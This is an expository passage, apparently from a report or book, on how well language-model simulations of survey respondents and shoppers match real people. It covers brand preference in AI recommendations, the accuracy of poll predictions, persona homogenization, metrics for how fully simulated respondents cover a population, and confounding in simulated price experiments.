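Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested whether a brand name outweighs other information in AI product recommendations. They showed GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and description, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

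A slightly higher rating or lower price ended this monopoly. Comparing a real brand with an invented one, Chu and Hou estimated that the invented brand would win half the time if its rating were only 0.075 stars higher or its price 7.3% lower. When the invented product was clearly better, the models recommended it about 97% of the time. The advantage it needed varied by model. At the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini but only 22% with Claude Sonnet.

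Brand names therefore acted as a tiebreaker. The coffee survey was similar to a tie, because a question about buying from Dunkin' gives the model a brand name and no other product information. Models should rely less on fame in a concept test that gives prices and features. But a forecaster who treated the models' choices as demand would then predict that most of a market could switch brands over a rating difference of less than a tenth of a star.

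Models' preference for known names is weaker and less uniform when they book hotels. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels and estimated how much each attribute affected the booking. Five models mostly took whichever hotel came first. Eleven of the other 23 preferred each of the five big chains to an independent hotel with the same price and measured quality. That number fell to seven once Kireyev also accounted for neighborhood, so part of the apparent brand preference was about location.

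The models' choices favored different chains, and two models from the same company were no more alike than two from different companies. If forecasters used these choices to predict the same travelers' bookings, most of the resulting brand rankings would have to be wrong.

### Questions that pollsters ask constantly

AI predictions of opinion polls show a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar subjects. In a study published for Verasight in June 2026, Morris and colleagues tested digital twins on 16 questions. They drew 1,000 simulated adults from census records and used about 15,000 Verasight interviews to estimate each one's party, ideology, 2024 vote and other attitudes. GPT-5.4 then estimated the probability that each simulated adult would give each answer.

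This test produced the 2.1-point error on approval of President Trump and a 1.8-point error on which party people would back for Congress. The error was 10.1 points on whether people would consider a third-party candidate and 11.0 on a choice between tax cuts and social spending. The largest error, 12.8 points, was on how much people had heard about the January 2026 strike on Venezuela, which happened after the model's training.

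GPT-5.4 did about as well as the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and combining it with a Claude model or adding more agents left the average error essentially unchanged. Giving the simulated people a briefing on current news made most answers worse, because they all moved toward the national picture in the briefing. Having the model reason about each person step by step helped most, cutting the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

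The good results on approval and voting may be due to familiarity, since pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump that a model may have read, or to party loyalty. Morris and colleagues note that party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in answers to these two questions. The simulated adults got those traits from Verasight's interviews with 15,000 people, and the benchmark percentages came from the same people. Some of the accuracy on approval may therefore be due to Verasight's human data.

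*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) compared GPT-5.2's answers with those of 2,000 adults on 52 questions. The average error was 14.5 points overall, 12.1 for politics and 23.4 for health care. One of the smallest errors, 3.8 points, was on interest in visiting an imaginary "Trump Land" theme park. A model is unlikely to have read poll results on that, but it could guess the answer from the persona's 2024 vote. Party loyalty does little to predict views on whether employers respect online degrees or personal experience of inadequate medical care, and the errors on those questions were 33 and 30 points.

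Familiarity and party loyalty both suggest that good results on presidential approval reveal little about how well a model will predict coffee sales.

### Recall as false accuracy

A model can accurately forecast the answer to a much-polled question by repeating an answer it has read. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models and found that they could accurately recall the questions in published psychological questionnaires and understood how to score them.

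An out-of-sample test, which uses outcomes the model could not have read about, removes the problem. When that is impossible, a forecaster can compare the model with a free guess, such as the last published poll:

skill = 1 − (forecast's error ÷ free guess's error)

A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means the forecast is no better than the baseline guess, and a negative number means it is worse. If the baseline guess is last month's poll, and that poll differs from this month's by 2 points, a simulated poll that misses by 2.1 points has a skill of −0.05, even though a 2.1-point error looks excellent on its own.

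Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, compared simulated panels with direct questions to the same models, using survey questions that let people tick every answer that applies. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On published surveys, panels of up to 500 personas missed the real percentages by 12.39 points on average. Asking the same model for the national percentages, with no personas, cut the average error to 6.27 points and was more accurate in all nine comparisons. Asking each persona for probabilities had a slightly lower average error, 5.34 points, but beat the direct question in only four of the nine. A simulated panel that matches a published survey may therefore be no more accurate than a single question to the same model.

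Doudkin then calculated previously unpublished figures for the percentage of people in three narrow demographic groups who had experienced events such as an emergency room visit. A baseline that assumed every group matched the public national figures missed by 7.00 points. The direct question missed by 7.47 points and the better of the two persona methods by 7.65, so their skill was −0.07 and −0.09. The gaps are small, and the persona method beat the baseline in three of six comparisons, but the results suggest that neither method improved on the national figures.

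Doudkin works for a company with a commercial interest in simulated panels, and the results go against that interest. They do not prove that the models recalled the published surveys, because a model could also estimate national percentages well from general knowledge. Models declined when Doudkin asked them to reproduce the published tables. Forecasts of future events are a cleaner test, and the 2026 Senate races provided one for Verasight's simulated voters.

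### When popularity is a good guess

Popularity is often a sensible starting point for predicting demand, since brands become famous partly because many people buy them. Market researchers also find that smaller brands have fewer buyers, who are slightly less loyal. Models can pick up some of this. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, asked three AI systems 250 business and shopping questions in February and again in September 2026. Both times, how often the answers named a brand was associated with the brand's size.

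Żatuchin, who is affiliated with the vendor Rankfor.AI, cautions that this naming rate is no evidence of buyers' awareness or choices. A popularity ranking may still put the products in roughly the right order, and a test on choosing a sushi assortment uses one as a baseline. In the coffee study, the model correctly identified the leading brands, but its percentages were badly off.

A new brand has no existing popularity on which to base a prediction. In *Generative Brand Choice*, a University of Chicago dissertation, Lee (2025) tried to predict demand for such brands from written descriptions, using data on energy drink purchases by 465,000 Americans in 2022. Lee scored each brand in each zip code by taking the logarithm of the ratio of its market share to the share of shoppers who bought none of the brands. GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of the brands and zip codes, and Lee fine-tuned the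 open model Llama 2 70B, training it further to predict the scores from those descriptions. Lee then tested the model on brands left out of that training, including Celsius, a drink marketed for health and metabolism.

The table gives the mean squared error (the average squared miss) for the brands that Lee held out. The last column expresses this error as the factor by which a typical forecast of the ratio between the two shares was too high or too low.

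| Method | Mean squared error | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 without fine-tuning | 4.09 | 7.6 |
| Standard text-analysis model | 2.16 | 4.3 |
| Calories and caffeine only | 1.64 | 3.6 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 1.61 | 3.6 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the error in Lee's model, but the model was still barely better than a simple one that used only calories and caffeine. The advantage of Lee's model was in ranking zip codes. The correlation between its predicted scores and the actual scores was 0.34, so the predictions accounted for about 12% of the variation. The simpler model ranked the zip codes in the wrong order and would have led Celsius to launch in the wrong places. A company could use Lee's model to choose where to sell first, but not to decide how much to produce.

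The test was also not fully out-of-sample. Lee withheld Celsius sales from the fine-tuning data, but Celsius was already on the market, and the training data for both GPT-4 and Llama 2 may have included text about it.

Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025), in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, found that without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people's willingness to pay for existing features of household products and computers. It needed fine-tuning to accurately predict their willingness to pay for new features.

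## Personas that are too much alike

In Verasight's coffee survey, most of the GPT-5 personas wanted the same pumpkin latte, even though they differed in age, income and state. The real respondents split among several drinks. Researchers call this homogenization, meaning that simulated people differ from one another less than real people do. It produces spread errors, which can be large even when a forecast's average is about right.

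### From a group to its typical member

A persona such as "a Catholic woman with a degree" fits millions of people who disagree with one another. A model that always returns the persona's most likely answer predicts the same response for all of them and misses the minority views.

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, give a reason why a model might do this. Suppose a share p of a group would say yes, and a model answering for a random member of the group says yes with probability q. The chance that the two answers match is

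match rate = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

If a share p of the group would say yes and the model says yes with probability q, the match rate changes with q at a rate of 2p − 1. When p is above one half, this rate is positive, so the match rate is highest when the model always says yes. With p at 60%, a model that says yes 60% of the time matches 52% of people, and a model that always says yes matches 60%. With more than two options, the match rate is a weighted average of the options' real shares. It cannot exceed the largest share, so always giving the most common answer again maximizes the match rate.

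Post-training is more likely than pretraining to push models toward the majority view. Li and colleagues infer that training for accuracy has this effect whatever mix of opinions the training text contains, but their argument fits post-training better than pretraining. In pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, so a model minimizes its average penalty by giving the true proportions. For a group that splits 60–40 in favor of "yes", a model that puts 60% on "yes" has an average penalty of 0.67, and a model that puts 99% on "yes" has one of 1.85. The results for OLMo-2 also suggest that post-training is the cause.

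The same arithmetic distorts a common test of synthetic respondents, which counts how often the simulated answer matches the real person's. Li and colleagues calculated that, on an abortion question, a perfect replica of the public would match 44% of the time if it drew each answer from the real distribution for people with the same sex, race, education and religion. Always giving each subgroup's most common answer would match 56% of the time. GPT-4 matched 49% of the time, more often than the perfect replica, so a company that picks a model by its match rate will tend to pick one whose simulated people are too much alike.

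### Variation between groups and within them

Total variance is the sum of two parts. Variance between groups measures how far the groups' averages lie from the overall average. Variance within groups measures how much the members of each group differ from one another. For a yes-or-no question, the variance within a group is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of the group that answers yes. It is largest at an even split and zero when everybody agrees.

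In the table, two groups of equal size differ by 20 points on whether they would buy a product. One simulation gives each group's most common answer, and the other pulls both groups toward the middle.

| | Group A buys | Group B buys | Everyone | Variation between groups | Variation within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Commonest answer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
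| Pulled to the middle | 52% | 48% | 50% | 0.0004 | 0.2496 |

Both simulations match the real overall figure exactly and have the correct total variation, 0.25. But only 4% of the real variation is between the groups, while in the most-common-answer simulation all of it is. A company that relied on that simulation would stop advertising to group B, which supplies 40% of its buyers.

When every persona gives its group's most common answer, the simulation can hide differences between groups as well as exaggerate them. Suppose 70% of group A and 60% of group B would buy, and the groups are the same size. The simulation has everybody in both groups buying, so the 10-point gap disappears and the overall forecast is 100% instead of 65%. Whether the simulation hides or exaggerates a difference depends partly on whether most people in both groups would make the same choice. In a pricing forecast,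 if all simulated buyers have the same willingness to pay, demand drops from everyone to no one above a single price instead of falling gradually, which can change the price a seller picks.

Describing personas in more detail moves variation from within groups to between them. Among real people, splitting Catholics into Catholic men and Catholic women does this without changing the total variation. But if each persona in a simulation gives a fixed answer, all the variation is between personas, so adding traits can make the simulated population more varied overall. Li and colleagues suggest this as a way to restore some variety, though their own results show a drawback.

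### How much variety survives

Li and colleagues used two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, one on abortion and one on policy toward unauthorized immigrants. They sorted the survey's 6,475 respondents by sex, race, education and religion into 395 subgroups and made one persona for each. They tested GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models from Meta, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They used the probability that each model gave to each option rather than sampling answers, so random variation in sampling could not affect the results.

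A subgroup counted as near-unanimous if more than 95% of it gave the same answer. On abortion, 40% of the real subgroups were near-unanimous, compared with 80% of the subgroups simulated by GPT-4 and by the largest Llama. On immigration, the figure was 30% for the real subgroups and close to 100% for those simulated by GPT-4 and the two larger Llamas.

The human figures are too high because many subgroups were very small, so the real gap is wider. The average subgroup had only about 16 respondents, many had far fewer, and a subgroup of one person is always unanimous. For example, the survey reached 40 Hindus and 46 Muslims, and the sorting could spread them over as many as 60 combinations of sex, race and education. For the same reason, the middle-sized Llama's 40% on abortion, which equals the human figure, is poor evidence that the model had the right amount of variety. The smallest Llama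 was less homogenized than the others and also usually less accurate, as the match-rate argument predicts.

Adding traits to the personas changed the national forecast. With no persona, or with a persona that gave only sex, race and education, GPT-4's main answer on abortion was that a woman should always be able to obtain one. When the personas also gave a religion and Li and colleagues weighted them to match the population, its main answer became that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. About 50% of the real respondents chose the first position and 23% chose the second. For female personas, the match rate fell from about 0.5 to about 0.35. The religious label seems to have brought out a stereotype strong enough to reverse the result. In a real survey, dividing women into smaller groups cannot change their overall result, because it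 is the sum of the groups' answers.

In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) found even less variety in a newer model, GPT-5.4. They gave it the personas of 2,012 people in Singapore who had taken part in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each persona included 14 traits, such as age, job, religion, ethnicity and parents' education. They ran each persona 30 times, which made 60,360 synthetic respondents. Each respondent answered 8 questions about immigration and 19 about whether acts such as theft or divorce are ever justifiable.

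The average synthetic answer typically differed from the average human answer by about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate error. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their average, was only 23% to 24% as large for the synthetic answers as for the human ones. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, averaged only about 10% of the human variance across questions. The synthetic answers varied less on all 27 questions, five of which are shown in the table. The immigration question has a scale from 0 to 2, and the others run from 1 (never justifiable) to 10.

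| | Real average | Synthetic average | Real standard deviation | Synthetic standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 | 2.86 | 1.24 |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 |
| Immigrants fill important jobs | 1.24 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.01 |

On eight questions, all 60,360 answers were identical. Seven of the questions were about serious wrongs such as theft, bribery and terrorism, and the synthetic respondents always answered 1. Some real people give higher answers, perhaps because they are thinking of a desperate thief or misread the scale. Because the scale starts at 1, losing this variety makes the simulated average too low.

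Homosexuality was the exception, with synthetic answers showing about 70% of the human standard deviation. Lam and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 treats it as Singapore's only active moral dispute. If so, a model may mainly reproduce disagreements that people argue about in print and miss quieter ones. Despite the extra variety, the average answer was still inaccurate, because the synthetic respondents were considerably more accepting of homosexuality than the real ones.

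Lam and colleagues ran the survey once with a fresh call for each question or small block of questions, and once with the whole questionnaire in a single call. The answers kept 24% and 23% of the human variety, respectively. The single call came slightly closer to the real averages and cost about $302, compared with $604 for the separate calls. The study covered one model and one country, Singapore. Lam and colleagues point out that there is little training text about Singapore, so the loss of variety may be smaller for Americans.

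### Exaggerated and flattened groups

In September 2026, Smith and five co-authors compared digital twins with real polls for Pew Research Center. The twins exaggerated differences between groups, and nearly all of them gave the same answer to some questions, which fits the second row of the table of two groups. Pew writes elsewhere that studies have generally found that AI estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate how much the public disagrees.

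A June 2026 Verasight study by Morris and colleagues found instead that GPT-5.4's estimates for every group were too close to an even split, as in the third row of the table. The estimates were off by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the public as a whole.

The way each study got its answers may explain the difference. Verasight's model gave a probability for every answer, so it could spread its probabilities out when it was unsure about a person. Averaging many of these guesses moves each group toward the middle. A model that must pick one answer per person can't show that uncertainty, so one would expect nearly all its personas to give the same answer. Other differences between the two studies could matter as much.

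A political campaign would wrongly conclude from exaggerated groups that the other party's voters are out of reach, and from flattened groups that they are easy to win over.

Either error can be present even when the overall figure is accurate, because errors in different groups can cancel out. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* summarizes the company's first test, which used common political questions. The simulated percentages for the whole population came within about 4 points of the real ones, but the errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest subgroups. Companies that use synthetic surveys to study small groups, because real members are expensive to find, are therefore relying on the least accurate results.

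Asking a model directly for the distribution of a group's answers avoids part of the problem. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes an experiment by Prolific, an online survey platform that depends on demand for human respondents. Prolific surveyed 996 Americans on politics and consumer matters, then tried to reproduce the results with a language model. The error was three times as large with personas built from demographic traits as with a request for the overall distribution. On the Pew questions, GPT-4o's error had been twice as large with personas.

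### Whether the simulated people exist

A survey simulation can get the right share of each answer to every question and still consist of respondents whose combinations of answers no real person gives. Suppose half a population says yes to all ten questions in a survey and the other half says no to all ten. A simulation that flips a fair coin for each answer gets the right percentages, 50% yes on every question. But most of its respondents say yes to about five of the ten questions, which no real person does, and only about one in 500 has the same set of answers as anyone in the population.

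This is a dependence error, an error in how answers to different questions go together. Lam and colleagues measured it in Singapore by comparing how strongly each pair of answers was associated in the synthetic and real data. The synthetic and real strengths had a correlation of only 0.28 to 0.42 across pairs of immigration questions, and 0.57 to 0.69 across pairs of moral questions.

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, by Yusuke Kumagae of the Japanese advertising group Hakuhodo DY Holdings and Masahiro Kaneko, compares whole respondents instead of pairs of answers. It treats each person's 100 answers as one point. The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers, with each difference scaled from 0 to 1. On a ten-point scale, answers of 3 and 6 are 3/9, or 0.33, apart. When a question's options have no order, any two different answers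 are 1 apart.

For every real respondent, Kumagae and Kaneko find the nearest simulated respondent. They then take the distance within which 95% of the real respondents have such a neighbor, and divide it by the same distance measured from real respondents to other real ones:

respondent coverage gap = distance from real to simulated ÷ distance from real to real

If 95% of people have another real person within a distance of 0.20, but the distance has to be 0.25 for 95% to have a simulated person within it, the gap is 0.25 / 0.20, or 1.25. A gap of 1 means the simulated people cover the population as well as a second human sample would. When Kumagae and Kaneko replaced the simulated sample with a second human one, the gap was 1.001 on one survey and 1.000 on the other, so the measure works as intended.

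The off-support ratio measures how far each simulated respondent is from the nearest real person, using the same denominator as the coverage gap. If it is above 1, the simulation contains people unlike anyone real. If it is below 1 and the coverage gap is above 1, the simulated people cluster around typical respondents and miss the unusual ones, a pattern called contraction.

Kumagae and Kaneko drew 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies. They formed demographic groups by fixing up to eight traits, kept only groups with at least 100 real members, and had each of six models simulate 100 respondents per group. The model answered one question at a time and saw up to three of the same simulated person's earlier answers. The models were GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B, gpt-oss-20b and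 Llama 3.3 70B, all run in September 2026.

Three statistical methods served as baselines. The independent-draws method picks each answer at random according to its real share in the group, regardless of the person's other answers. The copula method also reproduces how strongly each pair of answers goes together. The two-type method treats each group as a mixture of two kinds of people. In the table, WVS is the World Values Survey and ANES is the election study. "Corrected" is the gap after Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the simulated answers to match the real shares on every question.

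| | WVS gap | WVS gap, corrected | WVS off-support | ANES gap | ANES gap, corrected | ANES off-support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
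| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.15 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | – | 0.99 | 1.25 | – | 1.08 |
| Copula | 1.04 | – | 0.95 | 1.09 | – | 0.98 |
| Two types | 1.11 | – | 0.96 | 1.14 | – | 0.95 |

All six models did worse than independent draws on both surveys. This is surprising because independent draws ignore the links between a person's answers, such as the tendency of people who oppose abortion to attend church. But they start from the real share of each answer, so they have the right amount of variety on every question. The models' average error in these shares was between 0.31 and 0.45 per question in the World Values Survey, against 0.09 for independent draws, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap.

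The corrected columns support this explanation. Once the models had the right shares, all six did better than independent draws on both surveys, so they capture something about which answers go together. The correction removed between 29% and 50% of each model's excess over 1. The rest remains because the models don't combine answers the way people do. They still did much worse at this than the copula, which uses only the relationships between pairs of answers.

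One objection is that the comparison favors the yardsticks, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they used for the test. They accept that the yardsticks are reference points rather than competing methods, and they also ran a version with different people for fitting and testing. Every model still did worse than every yardstick, except that Llama 3.3 70B tied with independent draws on the election study (1.273 against 1.272). The correction is also limited as a practical remedy, because it needs the real answers to every question in every group, which is the survey the simulation was supposed to replace.

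An older measure misses all of this. It averages each demographic group's answers to each question, calculates how the averages for different questions vary together across groups, and compares that pattern with the real one. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that this measure cannot detect simulated people whose answers are combined unrealistically. Shuffling the answers to a question among the members of a group leaves the group's average and the score unchanged, even though it breaks the links between each person's answer to that question and their other answers. In the World Values Survey, independent draws scored 0.994 on this measure, while two halves of the real sample scored 0.995 against each other.

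### Larger models, more reasoning and more people

Kumagae and Kaneko also varied the settings on a smaller set of groups, 41 from one survey and 37 from the other, so the values differ slightly from those for the full set.

| | WVS gap | WVS off-support | ANES gap | ANES off-support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, no reasoning | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 1.19 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, high reasoning | 1.21 | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
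| GPT-5.4 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 1.26 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 0.83 | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.24 | 0.69 | 1.25 | 0.76 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 1.11 |

The larger models covered the population better in three of the four comparisons, and on the election study they did about as well as independent draws. Their personas also contracted more. In the election study, GPT-5.4 nano's personas were too unusual, while GPT-5.4's were too ordinary. Each call to GPT-5.4 cost about 12 times as much as a call to nano, and each call to Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about 33 times as much as one to Flash-Lite.

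Reasoning had a similar effect. Most of GPT-5.4 nano's improvement came from turning reasoning on, and raising it from low to high added little. gpt-oss-20b barely improved, and its gap on the election study was the same at high reasoning as at low. In both models, more reasoning brought more contraction. This resembles the result with gambles, where step-by-step reasoning led models to give every participant the same textbook choice.

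All six models did better on both surveys when they saw all of a simulated person's earlier answers instead of up to three. In two of the twelve cases, this brought a model clearly below independent draws. Gemma 4 12B fell from 1.21 to 1.11 on the World Values Survey, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 1.27 to 1.16 on the election study. The copula still did better in every case.

Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's answers more random, barely improved coverage. For Qwen3.5 9B on the World Values Survey, raising it from 0.1 to 1.5 reduced the gap only from 1.29 to 1.26, while the off-support ratio rose from 0.81 to 1.09. The added randomness produced more personas that match no real people and reached few of the real people the model had missed.

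Simulated samples cover more of the population as they grow, but the improvement is slow. With 10,000 simulated respondents per group instead of 100, independent draws on the World Values Survey reached a score of 1.003, about as good as 100 real people. The three models that Kumagae and Kaneko ran at that size still scored between 1.09 and 1.13. If the trend continued, they would need 500,000 to 700,000 simulated respondents per group to reach 1. They would probably need more, because the improvement was already slowing.

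How much contraction matters depends on which people a forecast is about. The coverage gap uses the 95th percentile, so it depends on the people who are hardest to cover. At the median, which describes how well the simulation covers the more typical half of the population, the three contracting models from the main test (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 12B and Llama 3.3 70B) beat independent draws in five of six comparisons. Simulations like theirs may be good enough to forecast what ordinary customers want from a mass-market product. But a niche product sells to the people they leave out, and reweighting the personas cannot add those people, since it changes only the number of each existing persona.

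## Why simulated buyers respond wrongly to price

A seller choosing between two prices mainly needs to know how many buyers the higher one would drive away. Simulations often get this number wrong, and some simulated buyers even buy more as the price rises. To find out why, Gui and Toubia ran the same price experiment on people and on a language model in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2025).

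Gui and Toubia chose 40 popular grocery and household products from Walmart's website, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola at $8.26, and tested each at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price in steps of 20%. For the human benchmark, they surveyed 991 American adults, a sample meant to match the population. Each person saw every product once, at a random price, and said whether they would buy it. The researchers then prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, to act as a customer in a grocery store, giving it one product and one price at a time. They ran each combination of product and price 50 times, for 22,000 answers, and used the share of "purchase" answers as the forecast.

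Averaged over the 40 products, people bought less as the price rose, but the model predicted that purchases would first rise with the price and then fall. This pattern remained when Gui and Toubia left out the zero price, which is rare in shops and so perhaps hard to predict. A seller who trusted the model's predictions at low prices would raise the price of a discounted product, expecting to sell more of it.

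The people and the model were not tested in quite the same way. Each person answered 40 questions in a row, and someone who has just seen free cookies and a $60 pack of ham can tell that the prices are arbitrary. The model received only one price per call, so it had no such hint.

### What changes along with the price

A price experiment works because nothing else changes. A survey respondent paid the same amount for Coca-Cola last month and lives near the same shops whatever price the survey shows. But a model simulating a customer creates the customer and the shop anew on each call, filling in whatever the prompt leaves out from patterns in its training text. The price is one of the few details the prompt gives, so what the model fills in can change with the price.

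Gui and Toubia left blanks in a prompt that offered a 12-pack of Coca-Cola at a stated price. GPT-4o-mini had to fill in what the customer had paid last time, what a rival brand cost, and how many days remained before the product expired. All three numbers rose with the stated price. These guesses are sensible, since an expensive 12-pack often means an expensive shop, and shops mark down food that is about to expire. But they spoil the experiment, because price is no longer the only thing that changes. At $12, the Coca-Cola does not look expensive because everything else in the imagined shop costs more too. At $4, it is less of a bargain because its rivals are also cheap and it may be close to its expiry date.

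Confounding is the name for this problem, in which something else that affects the outcome moves together with the thing under test. A simple formula shows what it does to a demand curve:

slope of the simulated curve = effect of price alone + Cov(U, price) ÷ Var(price)

U stands for everything else that affects the purchase, and the last term is how much U changes for each extra dollar. Suppose one more dollar would reduce purchases by 6 percentage points if nothing else changed. If the model also assumes that a higher price means more expensive rivals and fresher stock, and these add 4 points per dollar, the simulated curve falls by only 2 points per dollar. If they add 8 points, the curve rises by 2. The curve would rise and then fall if the assumed changes outweighed the effect of the price itself at low prices but not at high ones. Simulated responses can also be too strong, as when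 GPT-4 overestimated the effects in a set of 70 American social science experiments.

A prompt that gives a price of $12 could mean either "what would customers do if someone set the price at $12?" or "what do customers do in places where the price happens to be $12?" Statisticians write these as P(buy | do(price)) and P(buy | price), and only the first is useful for choosing a price. Because the same prompt can mean either question, no model can answer both correctly when the answers differ. A better model might pick the intended meaning more often, but it would still have to guess.

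The evidence that these guesses cause the hump is indirect. In the main experiment, the blanks and the purchase question were in separate prompts, so the blanks show what GPT-4o-mini associates with a high price but not what determined its purchases. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, found a more specific cause when they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and had it reason before answering. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o treated a price of zero as a probable mistake, so the simulated customer declined. If the hump remains without the zero price, this cannot fully explain it unless an 80% discount also looks like a mistake to the model. In both explanations, the model takes the price as information about the situation, although the experimenter meant it as an arbitrary number.

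### Adding details to the prompt

The usual way to reduce confounding is to hold the other influences fixed, which in a prompt means stating them. This helps up to a point. Gui and Toubia had GPT-4o-mini invent 500 personas for each product, with traits such as age, income and household size, before showing it any price. They then asked each persona about every price. This moved the simulated demand curve closer to the human one, but the two still did not match.

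Gui and Toubia next told the simulated customers that a rival drink cost $8.26, Coca-Cola's regular price. The customers then bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost $8.26 or less and refused it whenever it cost more. Real shoppers would respond less uniformly, because some don't compare prices and some prefer Coca-Cola. Gui and Toubia attribute the result to focalism, the habit of giving too much weight to whatever a question mentions. Setting the randomness of the answers to zero for this test probably contributed too, because it makes personas more alike.

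An analyst with human data can add controls after the respondents have made their choices, but details in a prompt come before the simulated choice and can change it. Gui and Toubia measured the resulting error using a panel of real people who had taken the same price survey and a set of psychological tests. They gave the model progressively more of the panel members' traits and compared its purchase rates with the panel's.

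| Traits in the prompt | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 14 background traits, such as age, education and income | 22.5 |
| Plus a score for how freely the person spends | 9.7 |
| Plus discount rate and present bias (measures of impatience) | 9.9 |
| Plus risk aversion | 14.1 |
| Plus seven more scores, ending with environmental attitudes | 20.3 |
| Plus five personality traits | 19.3 |

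Adding a score for spending habits removed more than half of the error, but adding further scores brought most of it back. Focalism is a reasonable explanation, since few shoppers think about how risk-averse they are when buying a soft drink. But Gui and Toubia added the traits in only one order, so the error may have returned because of particular scores rather than the number of scores. Either way, nobody could have known to stop after the spending score without human answers to check against.

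Extra detail can also make a prompt more ambiguous. Gui and Toubia give the example of a customer who has read an article about sugar and sees Coca-Cola at $4.99 with a soda tax. The experimenter might be varying the price, the article or the sugar label, and the prompt does not specify which.

### Describing the experiment to the model

Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model about the experimental design. In the revised prompt, they state that a customer is taking a survey, that the price is random and equally likely to be anywhere between a stated minimum and maximum, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know the design. They call this unblinding, because experimenters normally keep participants blind to the design. The average error fell for every GPT model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by 1% to more than 60%.

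That comparison is confounded. The blind prompt told the model to be a customer, while the revised one told it to be an expert at predicting customers, and models often forecast better when asked for a forecast than when playing a role. The stated range also runs from zero to twice the regular price, so the model can now infer the regular price from the midpoint and work out whether an offer is cheap.

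In a rerun, Kong and colleagues kept the original customer prompt, added an instruction to reason, and varied only whether an opening paragraph described the study. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all reproduced the human pattern only with the paragraph. With it, GPT-4o's purchase rate fell steadily from nearly 100% at the lowest prices to about 40% at the highest. GPT-5 is much stronger than GPT-4o-mini but also failed without the paragraph, which suggests that better models alone will not solve the problem. The paragraph also stated the price range, so it is unclear whether the models needed to know that the price was random or just what a normal price was.

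Experimenters keep human participants blind to a study's purpose partly because people who know it may behave as they think the experimenter wants. A model told that a study varies prices could likewise produce a textbook demand curve that slopes down but has the wrong steepness. A seller should therefore check the size of the error as well as the direction of the slope. GPT-4o-mini's purchase rates missed the human ones by an average of 53.2 points when the prompt left out the study's design and 39.7 points when the prompt described it. Always answering 50% would miss by at most 50 points, so the forecasts made without the design were worse than that fixed guess, and those made with it were still poor.

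Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on the survey answers produced much larger gains. Gui and Toubia sorted the products into four groups, such as beverages and household supplies, and always tested the model on a group left out of training. They also tried adding 10,000 Amazon purchase records, which include no cases where people decided not to buy. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Data for fine-tuning | Prompts during fine-tuning | Error with a blind question | Error with the design described |
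|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Survey | Blind | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Survey | Design described | 13.0 | 11.3 |
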